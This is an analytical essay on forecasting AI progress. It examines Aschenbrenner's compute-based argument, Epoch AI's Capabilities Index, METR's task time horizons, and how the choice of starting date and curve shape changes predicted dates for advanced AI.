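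This adjustment assumes that release dates don't depend on how good the models are. The cost data are recorded once a year, but an AI company chooses when to release a model and may hold it back until the improvement is large enough to advertise. The recorded gains would then be large partly because the company waited, and a forecaster measuring from one launch to the next would miss the small steps in between.

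## How much capability one model generation adds

Farmer and Lafond could add one year's fall in cost to the next because they measured both in the same unit. A forecaster who counts AI generations also needs a unit, because three generations add three times as much capability as one only if each adds about the same amount. The best-known argument of this kind is in Situational Awareness, and part of it rests on much better evidence than a count of generations.

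### Two steps and two long trends

Aschenbrenner likens GPT-2 to a preschooler, GPT-3 to an elementary schooler, and GPT-4 to a smart high-schooler. He admits that the comparison is highly imperfect.

He explains the jump mainly by the growth of effective compute. OpenAI trained GPT-4 with 3,000 to 10,000 times as much computing power as GPT-2, and better algorithms made that power 10 to 100 times as effective. Together, these gains come to 4.5 to 6 orders of magnitude. He also credits "unhobbling", his term for changes that let a model use abilities it already has, for instance by working through a problem step by step. For the four years after GPT-4, he expects effective compute to grow by another 3 to 6 orders of magnitude, with a best guess of 5, so he expects a jump of similar size by the end of 2027.

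The growth rates come from long records. The computing power used to train leading models had grown by about half an order of magnitude a year for a decade and a half. Algorithms had improved at a similar rate in image recognition from 2012 to 2021, and apparently in language models too, though with more uncertainty. Aschenbrenner points out that scores on many tests rise predictably with compute. But only two cases, GPT-2 to GPT-3 and GPT-3 to GPT-4, support translating compute growth into stages of human development, and the compute data don't show how far beyond a smart high-schooler an AI researcher is.

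The trends also give slightly less than he needs. Half an order of magnitude a year from each source adds up to 4 orders of magnitude in four years, below even the low estimate of 4.5 for the earlier jump. His best guess of 5 requires companies to increase spending faster than the trend, which he considers plausible. Part of the earlier jump was also a one-off, because OpenAI went from a small experiment with GPT-2 to a data centre for GPT-3 in about a year. After that, it had to build a bigger cluster for each new model.

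### The forecast in December 2026

The compute trend held for the industry, at least until 2025, but not for the GPT series. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took about three times as much computing power to train as GPT-4, compared with 16 times if it had followed the trend. xAI's Grok 4, released a month before GPT-5, took about 24 times as much as GPT-4, above the trend. Epoch AI labels the figures for GPT-5 and Grok 4 speculative. Fried reports that OpenAI used more than 100,000 graphics chips to train GPT-6 Astra, in its largest training run yet, but outsiders can't calculate the total computing power without knowing how long the run lasted.

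Aschenbrenner's ideas about unhobbling have proved more accurate. In June 2024 he suggested that a small amount of reinforcement learning (training by reward) might teach models to plan, correct their errors and think for much longer. Three months later, OpenAI released o1, which reasons at length. He also expected chatbots to become agents that use a computer as a person would, and Astra works directly inside other software. He developed these ideas by asking what models still lacked, so their success is little evidence of whether counting generations works.

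People disagree about whether AGI has arrived. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, believes it has, but leaves users to decide whether Astra qualifies. Aschenbrenner defines AGI as a system that could fully automate his or his friends' jobs, including the work of an AI researcher. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models tested on real tasks from Epoch AI's work met the standard the organisation sets for its employees. But Aschenbrenner also expected models to outperform the best experts in a field, and the unreleased version of Claude that proved the Riemann hypothesis has arguably done that in mathematics.

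The date is also ambiguous. "AGI by 2027" could mean before 2027 begins, which is less than four weeks away, but the essay's calculations run to the end of that year. "Strikingly plausible" doesn't specify a probability, so if 2027 ends without AGI, that will count against the forecast, but nobody will be able to say by how much. Aschenbrenner also warned that progress could stall if companies ran out of training data.

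### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

To say that one jump is as big as another, a forecaster needs a scale that covers both. The ECI is the most developed attempt. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, it combines scores from 41 benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes the formula, which comes from educational testing, where examiners compare students who sat different exams:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

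C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, which determines how quickly scores rise with capability. When C equals D, the model should score 50 percent. Scores from models tested on both an easy benchmark and a hard one link the two, so Epoch AI can compare an old model with a new one even if they were never tested on the same benchmark. It estimates all the values of C, D and α together, without using release dates or training compute. It then rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

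The zero point is therefore arbitrary, and a model with a score of 165 is not 10 percent better than GPT-5. The effect of a given gain depends on the benchmark. Adding 14 points multiplies the odds of success, p/(1 − p), by e^(14α), where α is the benchmark's slope. On ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles with a slope of 0.21, the odds rise by a factor of 19, which takes a model from 50 percent to 95 percent. On WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks with a slope of 0.08, they rise by a factor of only 3, which takes a model from 50 percent to 75 percent.

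A single number can be a reasonable summary of a model's ability, because models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Epoch AI finds a median correlation of 0.68 between benchmarks from different categories and 0.79 within a category. But models do specialise. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives Astra an overall score of 166, with 170 for mathematics and 164 for software engineering, where it trails Claude Fable 5.1.

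*General capability*, a forum essay, makes a more basic objection by comparing the ECI to IQ, where going from 85 to 100 is not really the same increase in intelligence as going from 115 to 130. The size of the intervals comes from the statistical model. This hardly affects the ranking of models, but it affects any claim that one generation added twice as much as another, or that progress follows a straight line.

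The index also starts too late to test Aschenbrenner's comparison. Its standard data begin in 2023, so GPT-2 and GPT-3 have no scores, and nobody can use it to check whether progress since GPT-4 has matched the jump to GPT-4.

### Generations of unequal size

The table compares several steps, using Epoch AI's September 2026 data for models up to Claude Fable 5. Lee's article gave GPT-6 Astra a score of 166, but Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November 2026, *The Epoch Brief*, put it at 169 and Claude Fable 5.2 at 174. Astra's score may have changed because Epoch AI refits the whole index as results come in. The ranges for the newest models allow for a shift of three points.

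| Step | Days | Gain (ECI points) | Points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 | 716 | 11 | 6 |
| GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 | 161 | 12 | 28 |
| GPT-4 to GPT-5 | 877 | 24 | 10 |
| GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 | 259 | 9 | 12 |
| GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra | 392 | 16 to 19 | 15 to 18 |
| Claude Fable 5 to Fable 5.2 | 153 | 9 to 12 | 20 to 27 |

The index covers two full GPT generations. The first added 24 points and the second added 16 to 19. These gains are not very different, but two cases are too few for a reliable average, and the first figure is uncertain by about five points because older models have fewer scores. If OpenAI had called GPT-4.5 "GPT-5", the first gain would have been only 11 points.

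Version numbers are no better a guide to the size of smaller steps. Anthropic's move from Fable 5 to Fable 5.2 added about as much capability as OpenAI's move from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, which Epoch AI put at about 8 points on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) in an earlier fit. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* puts a year's progress at 0.55 units on its own scale, about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. That is about 13 ECI points, since 20 ECI points equal about 0.84 of the paper's units.

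The increase in training compute from one generation to the next varies even more. OpenAI increased it roughly 70-fold from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and again from GPT-3 to GPT-4, but only threefold from GPT-4 to GPT-5. Grok 4 took almost eight times as much compute as GPT-5 but scored three points lower. Neither a model's name nor the size of its training run is a reliable measure of the gain in capability.

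### The trend since September 2024

A forecaster can measure progress per year instead of per generation. Epoch AI's linear trend of 14 points a year begins in September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models. It covers 13 models that each set a record on release, the last in June 2026. For models without reasoning, from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, the rate was 6 points a year.

The trend had therefore changed shortly before the current straight line began. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI estimated gains of about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards, but warned that scores from before 2023 are very uncertain. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined the question more thoroughly by fitting eight kinds of curve to four measures of capability, using only the data up to a given date, and scoring each curve on how well it predicted later models.

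On three of the four measures, two separate lines fit the data best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves fit almost as well, so the test shows that progress sped up but not which curve to extend. The fourth measure, based on WeirdML, showed no acceleration, although it had only a year of data from before reasoning models. The other three rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where computers can check answers and training by reward works well. Progress may have sped up less on work that is harder to check.

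A forecaster who extended the earlier record would have missed this change. By June 2024, five models in a row had set new records, from GPT-4 at 126 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130. A line through the first and last rises 3 points a year and reaches 150 in early 2031, but GPT-5 reached 150 in August 2025. This hindcast is slightly artificial because it uses scores that Epoch AI calculated later. The Rosetta Stone paper's hindcast, from September 2024, was only slightly too low, so the choice of models and starting date matters a lot in such a short series.

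The newer trend has predicted scores well so far, with a possible exception in November. Extended to Astra's launch date, it gives 165.3, with a 90 percent prediction interval of 162 to 171. Astra's score is inside that range whether it is 166 or 169. For Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, the trend gives 167.9, with a range of 164.4 to 173.9, and the model's score of 174 is at the upper limit. But if the revision that raised Astra's score by three points also raised Fable 5.2's by the same amount, Fable 5.2 would score about 171 on the September scale, well within the range. We can't tell whether progress has sped up again without refitting the trend to the new data.

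Even a perfect forecast of the ECI would not show when AGI will arrive, because nobody knows what score AGI corresponds to. Neither of the two top-scoring models on the index met Epoch AI's standard for employees.

### Steps multiplied by intervals

Some forecasters multiply the number of generations still needed by the time between launches. In a 2023 forum discussion about AI that would transform the economy, one commenter counted the remaining progress in GPT-sized jumps. GPT-4 had taken about 10²⁵ operations to train, and the estimate under discussion for such AI centred on about 10³⁵. If a jump is two orders of magnitude, as from GPT-3 to GPT-4, that leaves five jumps, though the commenter thought two were more likely.

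OpenAI's release intervals have ranged from 13 to 34 months since GPT-3. Combining them with these counts would give a range from May 2025, if two 13-month intervals follow GPT-4, to early 2037, if five 34-month intervals do.

A bigger problem than the width of this range is that theteps and the intervals measure different things. Each step is a hundredfold increase in compute, but each interval is the time between product names. OpenAI released GPT-5 29 months after GPT-4, with a threefold increase in raw compute. That is half an order of magnitude, or a quarter of a step, since a full step is two orders of magnitude. Multiplying the number of steps by the time between names therefore doesn't give the time those steps would take.

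A consistent calculation divides orders of magnitude by orders of magnitude per year. The table uses Aschenbrenner's growth rates and starts from GPT-4's release in March 2023.

| Method | Two steps | Five steps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT release intervals | May 2025 to October 2028 | July 2028 to early 2037 |
| Effective compute, 1 order of magnitude a year | March 2027 | March 2033 |
| Raw compute, 0.5 orders of magnitude a year | March 2031 | March 2043 |

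The choice between the last two rows depends on which algorithms the estimate assumes. Effective compute is appropriate if it assumes the algorithms of 2023, because later algorithms will need less raw compute to do the same, and raw compute if it already allows for better algorithms. In both cases the growth rate may not last. Aschenbrenner expects growth to slow sharply after the early 2030s, when companies can't raise their spending much further.

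The forum discussion included the same confusion over units. The original poster replied that the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4 was more like three orders of magnitude of effective compute, and that the post's estimate was an upper bound. The poster's own estimate was 10³² operations with 2023 algorithms. That is seven orders of magnitude beyond GPT-4, which is 2.3 jumps of three orders of magnitude or 3.5 jumps of two. Counting orders of magnitude instead of jumps, at one a year, gives about seven years, or 2030. With the stated standard deviation of three orders of magnitude, the typical range is 2027 to 2033. The poster's overall median was still 20 to 30 years away, because regulation or other delays might intervene and the model might be wrong.

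### How far one release should move a forecast

GPT-5 disappointed many people in August 2025. Afterward, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research lowered the estimates he had made at the start of the year of when AI could fully automate AI research. He cut the chance of this happening by the start of 2029 from 25 percent to about 15 percent, and by the start of 2033 from 50 percent to about 45 percent.

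Bayes' rule shows how strong the evidence must have been. A probability of 25 percent is odds of 1 to 3, and 15 percent is odds of 3 to 17, so the odds of automation by 2029 fell to about 0.53 times their earlier value. That is the right change if what he saw in 2025 was about half as likely in a world where automation comes by 2029 as in one where it does not. For 2033 the factor is 0.82, so the evidence mattered much less. This difference makes sense because automation within four years would require fast progress right away, while eight years leaves room for a slow year.

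A reader asked Greenblatt whether he was reading too much into one model, GPT-5, since OpenAI might have wanted a cheap model that matched its competitors rather than the best one it could build. This is a fair objection to treating GPT-5 as a measure of what was possible, but Greenblatt was also responding to the rest of 2025. He had thought that much larger training runs and more reinforcement learning might produce a sudden jump, and by August they had not. He also expected further delays between AI completing long benchmark tasks and fully automating research, so his forecast for 2029 depended on several things happening quickly.

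The ECI gives a rough idea of how surprising GPT-5 was. A straight line through the five record-setting reasoning models before it predicts a score of 150.5 on its launch day, with an 80 percent prediction interval of 148 to 153. GPT-5 scored 150, almost exactly on trend, and including it lowers the slope only from 14.4 to 14.0 points a year. These are again scores from September 2026, which nobody had at the time. A forecaster who already expected that trend to continue had no reason to change their timeline, but Greenblatt did, because he had given some weight to a much faster pace.

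Progress since then fits his revised view fairly well. He expected a year or two of steady progress at roughly the recent pace, and progress on the ECI matched that until at least mid-2026. Nobody can check his 15 percent estimate until 2029. The latest models are a reason to move a little back towards shorter timelines. Adding Astra at 169 and Fable 5.2 at 174 to Epoch AI's 13 models raises the trend from 14.2 to 15.9 points a year, or to 14.9 if both scores are three points too high for the September scale. The time needed to gain 50 points then falls from 42 months to 38, or to 40 with the lower scores.

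Single steps vary much more than the trend. o3 set a record 16 days after Gemini 2.5 Pro and gained 2.4 points, a rate of 55 points a year. GPT-5 Pro gained 0.3 points in 61 days, a rate of less than 2 points a year. Both steps belong to the same steady trend, but applying the persistence rule to them would have produced a forecast of explosive growth in April 2025 and stagnation that October.

Sceptics make the same error when they infer a plateau from one weak model or a quiet year. Aschenbrenner noted in 2024 that some people had declared deep learning to be hitting a wall because little had come out since GPT-4. The best ECI score had indeed barely risen. Claude 3 Opus beat GPT-4 by only 0.3 points when it took the record almost a year later. Within another 18 months, the best score was 24 points higher.

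The sceptics were partly right about GPT-4.5. It came out in February 2025 with a score of 138, five points below the already available o1. This was some evidence that simply training larger models on more text was improving them less than before, and Greenblatt still thought so after GPT-5. But it was poor evidence that AI as a whole had stalled, because another way to improve models had already worked in o1.

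The lower limit of Epoch AI's 90 percent range, extended at its current slope, will pass 174 around August 2027. If no model has beaten Fable 5.2 by then, that would be real evidence of a slowdown, much better than one disappointing launch.

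## METR's time horizons and the choice of curve

METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, measures an AI model's ability by how long a person would need to do the same work. This unit is more familiar than an ECI score of 174, which means little to anyone who doesn't follow the index. Many forecasters extend METR's chart of these time horizons against release dates, and their curves can match on past data but reach the same level of ability years apart.

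### From timed tasks to a doubling time

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the method. METR first pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to complete tasks, and times them. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long. Each model then attempts every task several times on its own, and a program marks each attempt as a success or failure.

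For each model, METR fits a logistic curve to these results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the model's 50 percent time horizon (the task length at which its chance of success is one half), and β sets how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. With a horizon of 320 minutes and a β of 0.7, a model has a 76 percent chance of completing a one-hour task and a 26 percent chance of completing a 24-hour one. The same curve gives an 80 percent horizon of h/4^(1/β), or 44 minutes in this example.

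A model with a 50 percent chance of success at a given task length may still succeed every time on some tasks of that length and fail every time on others. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

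In the last step, METR plots the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line to the points. A straight line on this scale represents exponential growth, and its slope gives the doubling time.

### Why 25,000 attempts give only 14 points

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, released in January 2026, uses 228 tasks and gives new estimates for 14 models. At the usual eight attempts per task for each model, that is about 25,500 attempts, but they add at most 14 points to the trend line. More tasks make each model's estimated time horizon more precise, but they don't show whether the next model will fall on the line.

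The errors in these points are also correlated, because METR tests all the models on the same tasks. If a task that METR lists at ten hours really takes five, the estimated horizon is too long for every model that solves it. The models themselves are related too, since a company builds each one using much of what it learned from the last.

METR calculates its ranges for the doubling time by resampling task families, tasks and attempts. These ranges show how much the estimate might change with another set of tasks. They don't cover the chance that the next few models will depart from the trend, which is what a forecaster most needs to know.

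### Three doubling times for one threshold

METR has long used 167 hours, one month of full-time work, as a threshold. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released on 24 November 2025, had an estimated horizon of 320 minutes. Reaching 167 hours takes a 31-fold increase, or log₂(10,020/320) = 4.97 doublings. The table multiplies 4.97 by each of METR's doubling times.

| Models used | Doubling time (days) | Growth per year | 167-hour horizon |
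|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 | 3.6-fold | July 2028 |
| Since 2023 | 131 | 6.9-fold | September 2027 |
| Since 2024 | 89 | 17-fold | February 2027 |

The first row uses scores from the older version of the test for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which METR did not retest.

The choice of starting year moves the date by 17 months, more than the other uncertainties that METR reports. The 95 percent range for Opus 4.5's time horizon is 170 to 729 minutes, which gives dates from April 2027 to January 2028 at 131 days per doubling. The 95 percent range for that doubling time is 107 to 161 days, which gives dates from May 2027 to February 2028.

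Some writers do give a reason for their choice. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses the 131-day figure because companies have applied frontier AI to research tasks only in the more recent period. That is a sensible reason in a paper about AI-assisted research, but using this figure makes the assumed growth rate 50 percent higher than the full record would.

### Whether the pace changed in 2024

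METR said in March 2025 that progress might have sped up. Six leading models had come out since the start of 2024, from GPT-4o in May 2024 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. Between those two models, the time horizon rose from 9.2 to 56 minutes in 287 days. That is a doubling every 110 days, about twice the long-run pace of one every seven months.

As a hindcast, the table extends both paces from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 56 minutes and compares the results with METR's measurements of later models on the older version of the test. All figures are in minutes.

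| Model | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 110 days | Measured | 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, April 2025 | 66 | 77 | 94 | 48 to 165 |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 95 | 157 | 138 | 68 to 281 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, 19 November 2025 | 134 | 303 | 173 | 81 to 411 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 24 November 2025 | 136 | 313 | 289 | 110 to 1,268 |

All four models exceeded the slower forecast, and three fell short of the faster one. Every model's range contains both forecasts, so no single result can show which is right. The last two models, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and Opus 4.5, came out five days apart. The doubling time since Claude 3.7 Sonnet is 165 days if the series ends with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and 115 days if it ends with Opus 4.5.

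Still, four results above the slower line are decent evidence that the pace had changed. Because the models took the same test, METR considers comparisons between them somewhat more precise than the separate ranges suggest. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score might have been low by chance, which would make progress to every later model look faster than it was. But Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours, while even the 89-day doubling time, starting from Opus 4.5's 320 minutes, gives only about nine and a half hours.

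A forecaster who chose 2024 as the starting point in March 2025 made a claim that later models could test, but those models can't test the same choice when someone makes it in 2026, having already seen them. With eleven leading models, there are eight possible starting points that leave at least four models on the line, and even a steady trend with some noise would usually contain a stretch that looks faster. A forecaster who picks the starting point after seeing the data should either give a reason for it that doesn't come from the chart or use a method that accounts for the search.

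The arrival of reasoning models, which also improved faster on other measures of capability, is a good candidate for an outside reason for a break. But that would put the break in September 2024, not January. Greenblatt's figures put most of the speed-up later still, with a doubling time of 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025.

The scale itself may have exaggerated the change. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of task length. They found that 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult for AI than 2-minute tasks. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

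Leading models crossed this flat stretch between GPT-4 in 2023, at about four minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, at about an hour. Their horizons would have risen quickly in those two years even if their underlying ability had grown at a constant rate. But the flat stretch can't be the whole explanation, because growth stayed fast afterwards, even though difficulty rises fairly steadily with the logarithm of task length above 30 minutes. On the newer test, the horizon rose from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 320 minutes for Opus 4.5 in nine months, doubling every 113 days.

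That 113-day figure depends on the long tasks having the right lengths, but METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks listed at eight hours or more, and the other lengths are estimates. If Opus 4.5's true horizon was 160 minutes instead of 320 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was correct, the doubling time would be 193 days, almost exactly the old pace. An error that changed every task's length by the same factor would not affect the doubling time, because it would move the whole line up or down without changing its slope.

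*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested how much uncertainty in human completion times affects METR's results. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent, but the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. The analysis could not test one possible bias because METR has not published the necessary data. If METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people, the recorded times for those tasks would be too short relative to easier ones, and progress would look slower than it was.

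### Four curves through the same points

A forecaster who knows where to start the series still has to choose the shape of the curve. In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss (2026) fitted four shapes to the Time Horizon 1.1 results and used each to predict when the horizon would reach 125 years. Moss chose that figure because the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had used it in a model as a possible requirement for fully automating coding.

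| Curve | Mean date for a 125-year horizon | 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential, with a constant doubling time | July 2032 | June 2031 to October 2033 |
| Power law, which can speed up or slow down | June 2030 | December 2028 to January 2033 |
| Quadratic, with doublings that get faster | December 2029 | July 2028 to March 2032 |
| Saturating, with a ceiling on ability | almost never | – |

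The four curves predicted held-out results about equally well. Each range assumes that its curve is right, so a forecaster who can't choose between the first three has to allow for anything from mid-2028 to late 2033, and should keep some probability for the fourth. Moss also tried a curve that reaches infinity on a particular date, but the data hardly changed the prior assumption about that date.

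In a comment, a METR researcher pointed out that the organisation's data go back to GPT-2 in 2019, and guessed that only the exponential and a slightly accelerating power law would fit the whole period well. Earlier data can rule out some curves. METR reports that for models released from 2019 to March 2025, exponential growth fits much better than linear growth or hyperbolic growth, which would reach infinity at a finite date.

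Moss then refitted all four curves to the combined data, and their scores were even closer than before. Adding the older models introduced a visible kink, which none of the smooth curves followed well. If the pace changed once and then settled, two straight lines would be the right description, and the doubling time would now be constant. Fitting a quadratic to the same kink means assuming that this one change started an acceleration that never stops. Moss wanted to test a line with one break around the time of o1 but didn't. Data from before a change in pace can help show that the change happened, but they are of little use for choosing the curve that follows it.

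### The plateau at three hours

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argued the opposite in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, using the older version of METR's data. They fitted an S-shaped curve to 15 leading models, ending with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and found that its inflection point, where growth starts to slow, was 6 June 2025. They wanted to show that a plateau fitted the data about as well as continued exponential growth, not to make a firm forecast.

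The fitted curve reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point. METR's estimates for models released around then were 94 minutes for o3 (April 2025) and 109 minutes for Grok 4 (July 2025), so the curve must level off at roughly 200 minutes. When the paper came out in February 2026, METR's estimate for Opus 4.5 was above that ceiling at 289 minutes, although its 95 percent range started at 110. The range for Opus 4.6, released the same month, started at about 320 minutes, well above the ceiling.

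The S-curve had fitted past data closely, with a typical error of about 5 minutes compared with 18 for METR's exponential. But Ge and colleagues measured errors in minutes, whereas METR fitted its line to the logarithms of the time horizons. In minutes, an error of a factor of two on GPT-4 is about 5, while a 10% error on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max is 17, so the last few models determined most of the curve. Ge and colleagues noted that the comparison was not strictly fair, and that they had tested the curve only on the data used to fit it.

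They also proposed a second model that is harder to dismiss. It treats an AI model's horizon as the product of its basic ability and its reasoning ability, each of which follows its own S-curve. The estimated inflection points are November 2024 for basic ability and June 2026 for reasoning. They proved that a product of several such curves, spaced out in time, can keep growing rapidly until the last one levels off. Stine's envelope curve for vehicles was similar, with each new invention taking over from the last.

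This second model gives nearly the same horizons as METR's trend until July 2026, so results before then couldn't show which was more accurate. The evidence since then is against a slowdown. Claude Fable 5.2's ECI score in November was at or above the existing trend, and METR's newest tests still show exponential growth on some kinds of task. But the underlying argument doesn't depend on the estimated dates. If exponential growth requires a new breakthrough every few years, the chart can't show whether the next one will arrive.

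### When each doubling is easier than the last

Forecasters who expect acceleration also have an argument that doesn't depend on the data. An AI that could do everything a person can would have no longest task, so its time horizon would be infinite. Steady doubling never reaches infinity, so at some point the doublings would have to get faster. The argument doesn't show when they would speed up or by how much.

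In the AI Futures Project's model, one number controls the shape of the curve. A value of 1 means that every doubling of the time horizon requires the same amount of progress, and a value of 0.92 means that each doubling requires 8 percent less than the one before. Changing the value from 0.92 to 1 moved the model's date for superintelligence from 2034 to after 2045. According to METR, changing this number can move the date of the first AI able to automate coding anywhere between 2028 and 2050.

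A simplified calculation shows why such a small change matters so much. If the first doubling takes T days and each later one takes r times as long as the one before, n doublings take T × (1 − rⁿ)/(1 − r) days. Suppose T is 131 days and the horizon has to double 15 times, from 320 minutes to about 87 years of full-time work.

| Each doubling compared with the last | Time for 5 doublings | Time for 15 doublings |
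|---|---|---|
| 8 percent shorter | 1.5 years | 3.2 years |
| The same | 1.8 years | 5.4 years |
| 8 percent longer | 2.1 years | 9.7 years |

With r = 0.92, infinitely many doublings take a total of 131/0.08 days, or about four and a half years. The trend rule treated the invented company's shrinking release intervals the same way.

After three doublings at this rate, the doubling time would have fallen from 131 days to 102. METR's range for the 131-day figure is 107 to 161 days, so a few more models could hardly show whether r is 0.92 or 1. The forecaster therefore has to choose r mostly from prior belief, and anyone quoting a date from such a model should also give the value of r.

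### The upper limit of the test

By spring 2026 the best models could do most of METR's longest tasks. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) counts 19 software tasks that METR expected to take a person more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. When few tasks are too hard for a model, its results no longer show the task length at which its success rate falls below half, and small changes in the analysis have large effects on the estimated time horizon. The table gives estimates for Opus 4.6, mostly from a March 2026 analysis by METR.

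| Method | 50 percent horizon (hours) |
|---|---|
| METR's standard method | 12 |
| Leaving out tasks that are publicly available | 7.2 |
| Pretending it never failed a task under 15 minutes | 9 |
| Correcting for noise in task lengths | about 8, possibly 5 to 12 |
| 95 percent range for the standard method | 5.3 to 66 |

The third row is odd because better results on short tasks shouldn't lower the horizon. METR's curve has only two adjustable numbers, so a few failures on very easy tasks force it to slope gently and reach 50 percent at a longer task length. Without those failures, the curve is steeper and the horizon is shorter.

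These differences affect a forecast date less than the slope does. Going from 7.2 hours to 12 takes about three-quarters of a doubling, or about three months at 131 days per doubling.

On 8 May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos to its chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The 167-hour threshold is about ten times that, so METR could not have used this set of tasks to check a forecast of when a model would reach it.

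A forecast by Cotra, who works at METR, quickly ran into this limit. In January 2026, extending the trend gave a time horizon of slightly under 20 hours for the end of the year. Cotra raised this to 24 hours because of the possible speed-up, and put the chance of more than about 40 hours at 20 percent. After seeing Opus 4.6 in February, Cotra thought the year-end figure would be over 100 hours if anyone could measure it.

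Longer tasks may not solve the problem, because it is unclear what counts as a very long task. Cotra points out that a hundred-question school test is really a hundred short tasks, and that people usually divide a project lasting months among several workers. If most long projects can be split this way, an AI that reliably completes 80-hour tasks might manage projects of almost any length, and 125 years would be a poor threshold for automation. Longer horizons still matter, though, if someone has to understand the whole project to split it well.

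Even well below 16 hours, the horizon applies only to certain kinds of work. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve using a computer by sight. If those horizons also doubled every 131 days, they would reach any given length about two years later. Requiring a higher success rate also adds a delay. METR put Opus 4.5's 80 percent horizon at 42 minutes, nearly three doublings below its 50 percent horizon. Moss's method puts the 80 percent horizon at 110 minutes for a task of average difficulty for its length, and at 5 minutes for a task picked at random.

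*General capability* extends its objection about the ECI's unequal steps to every other measure of AI. The objection applies even to hours, because they measure the human's work. As Nguyen and Fithian's flat stretch shows, doubling the hours can be a large step for an AI in one part of the scale and almost none in another.

### Seven models connect the two versions

When METR changes its tasks, a forecaster has to connect the old scores with the new ones. Time Horizon 1.1 shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131, and the one since 2024 from 109 to 89. The two versions used slightly different sets of models, but METR attributes the change mainly to the new tasks, which lowered GPT-4's scores and raised GPT-5's. Switching from 165 to 131 days per doubling brings the September 2027 date forward by 169 days, whereas a model with twice Opus 4.5's horizon, released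 on the same day as Opus 4.5, would have brought it forward by only 131.

Costa's estimate that one old doubling equals about 1.2 new ones is based on only seven models. Leaving out one model at a time gives estimates from 1.13 to 1.28. Costa calculates that reliably detecting a 10 percent difference between versions would take about 31 shared models. Companies withdraw old models, so METR can't always test more.

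Costa's audit also shows why forecasters can't easily use training compute in place of release dates. Of the 27 closed models in the sample, 19 have no public estimate of training compute. All 35 models with downloadable weights have an estimate, but METR hasn't measured any of their time horizons. The few models with both figures are not a random sample, because companies have become more secretive over time.

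There is also little independent confirmation. METR produced 52 of the 71 measurements in the audit, using the same tasks and methods throughout. If those methods favour newer models, more of METR's results will repeat the error instead of revealing it. Measurements from a second organisation that timed different people on different tasks over several years would be more useful than another dozen from METR.

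### METR's results from November 2026

METR replaced the saturated test on 20 November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present the new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the new test includes far longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and that some capabilities are still improving exponentially.

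Models did worse on work that required judgement. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. As on other measures of capability, progress seems fastest on tasks that a computer can mark. A forecaster who extends that trend to choosing research directions assumes that skill at those tasks carries over.

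The pace may have changed again. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times, according to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). METR attributes most of the increase to AI doing research. If growth in time horizons sped up by the same factor, the 89-day doubling time would fall to about 45 days, with a range from 30 to 68.

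That would be a very large change, and the evidence for it covers one company for about a year. The best ECI score from any company stayed close to a straight line until at least June 2026. METR had access to internal information that, unlike a chart of release dates, could show whether AI was causing the speed-up. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outside forecasters can't check how strongly it supports the estimate.

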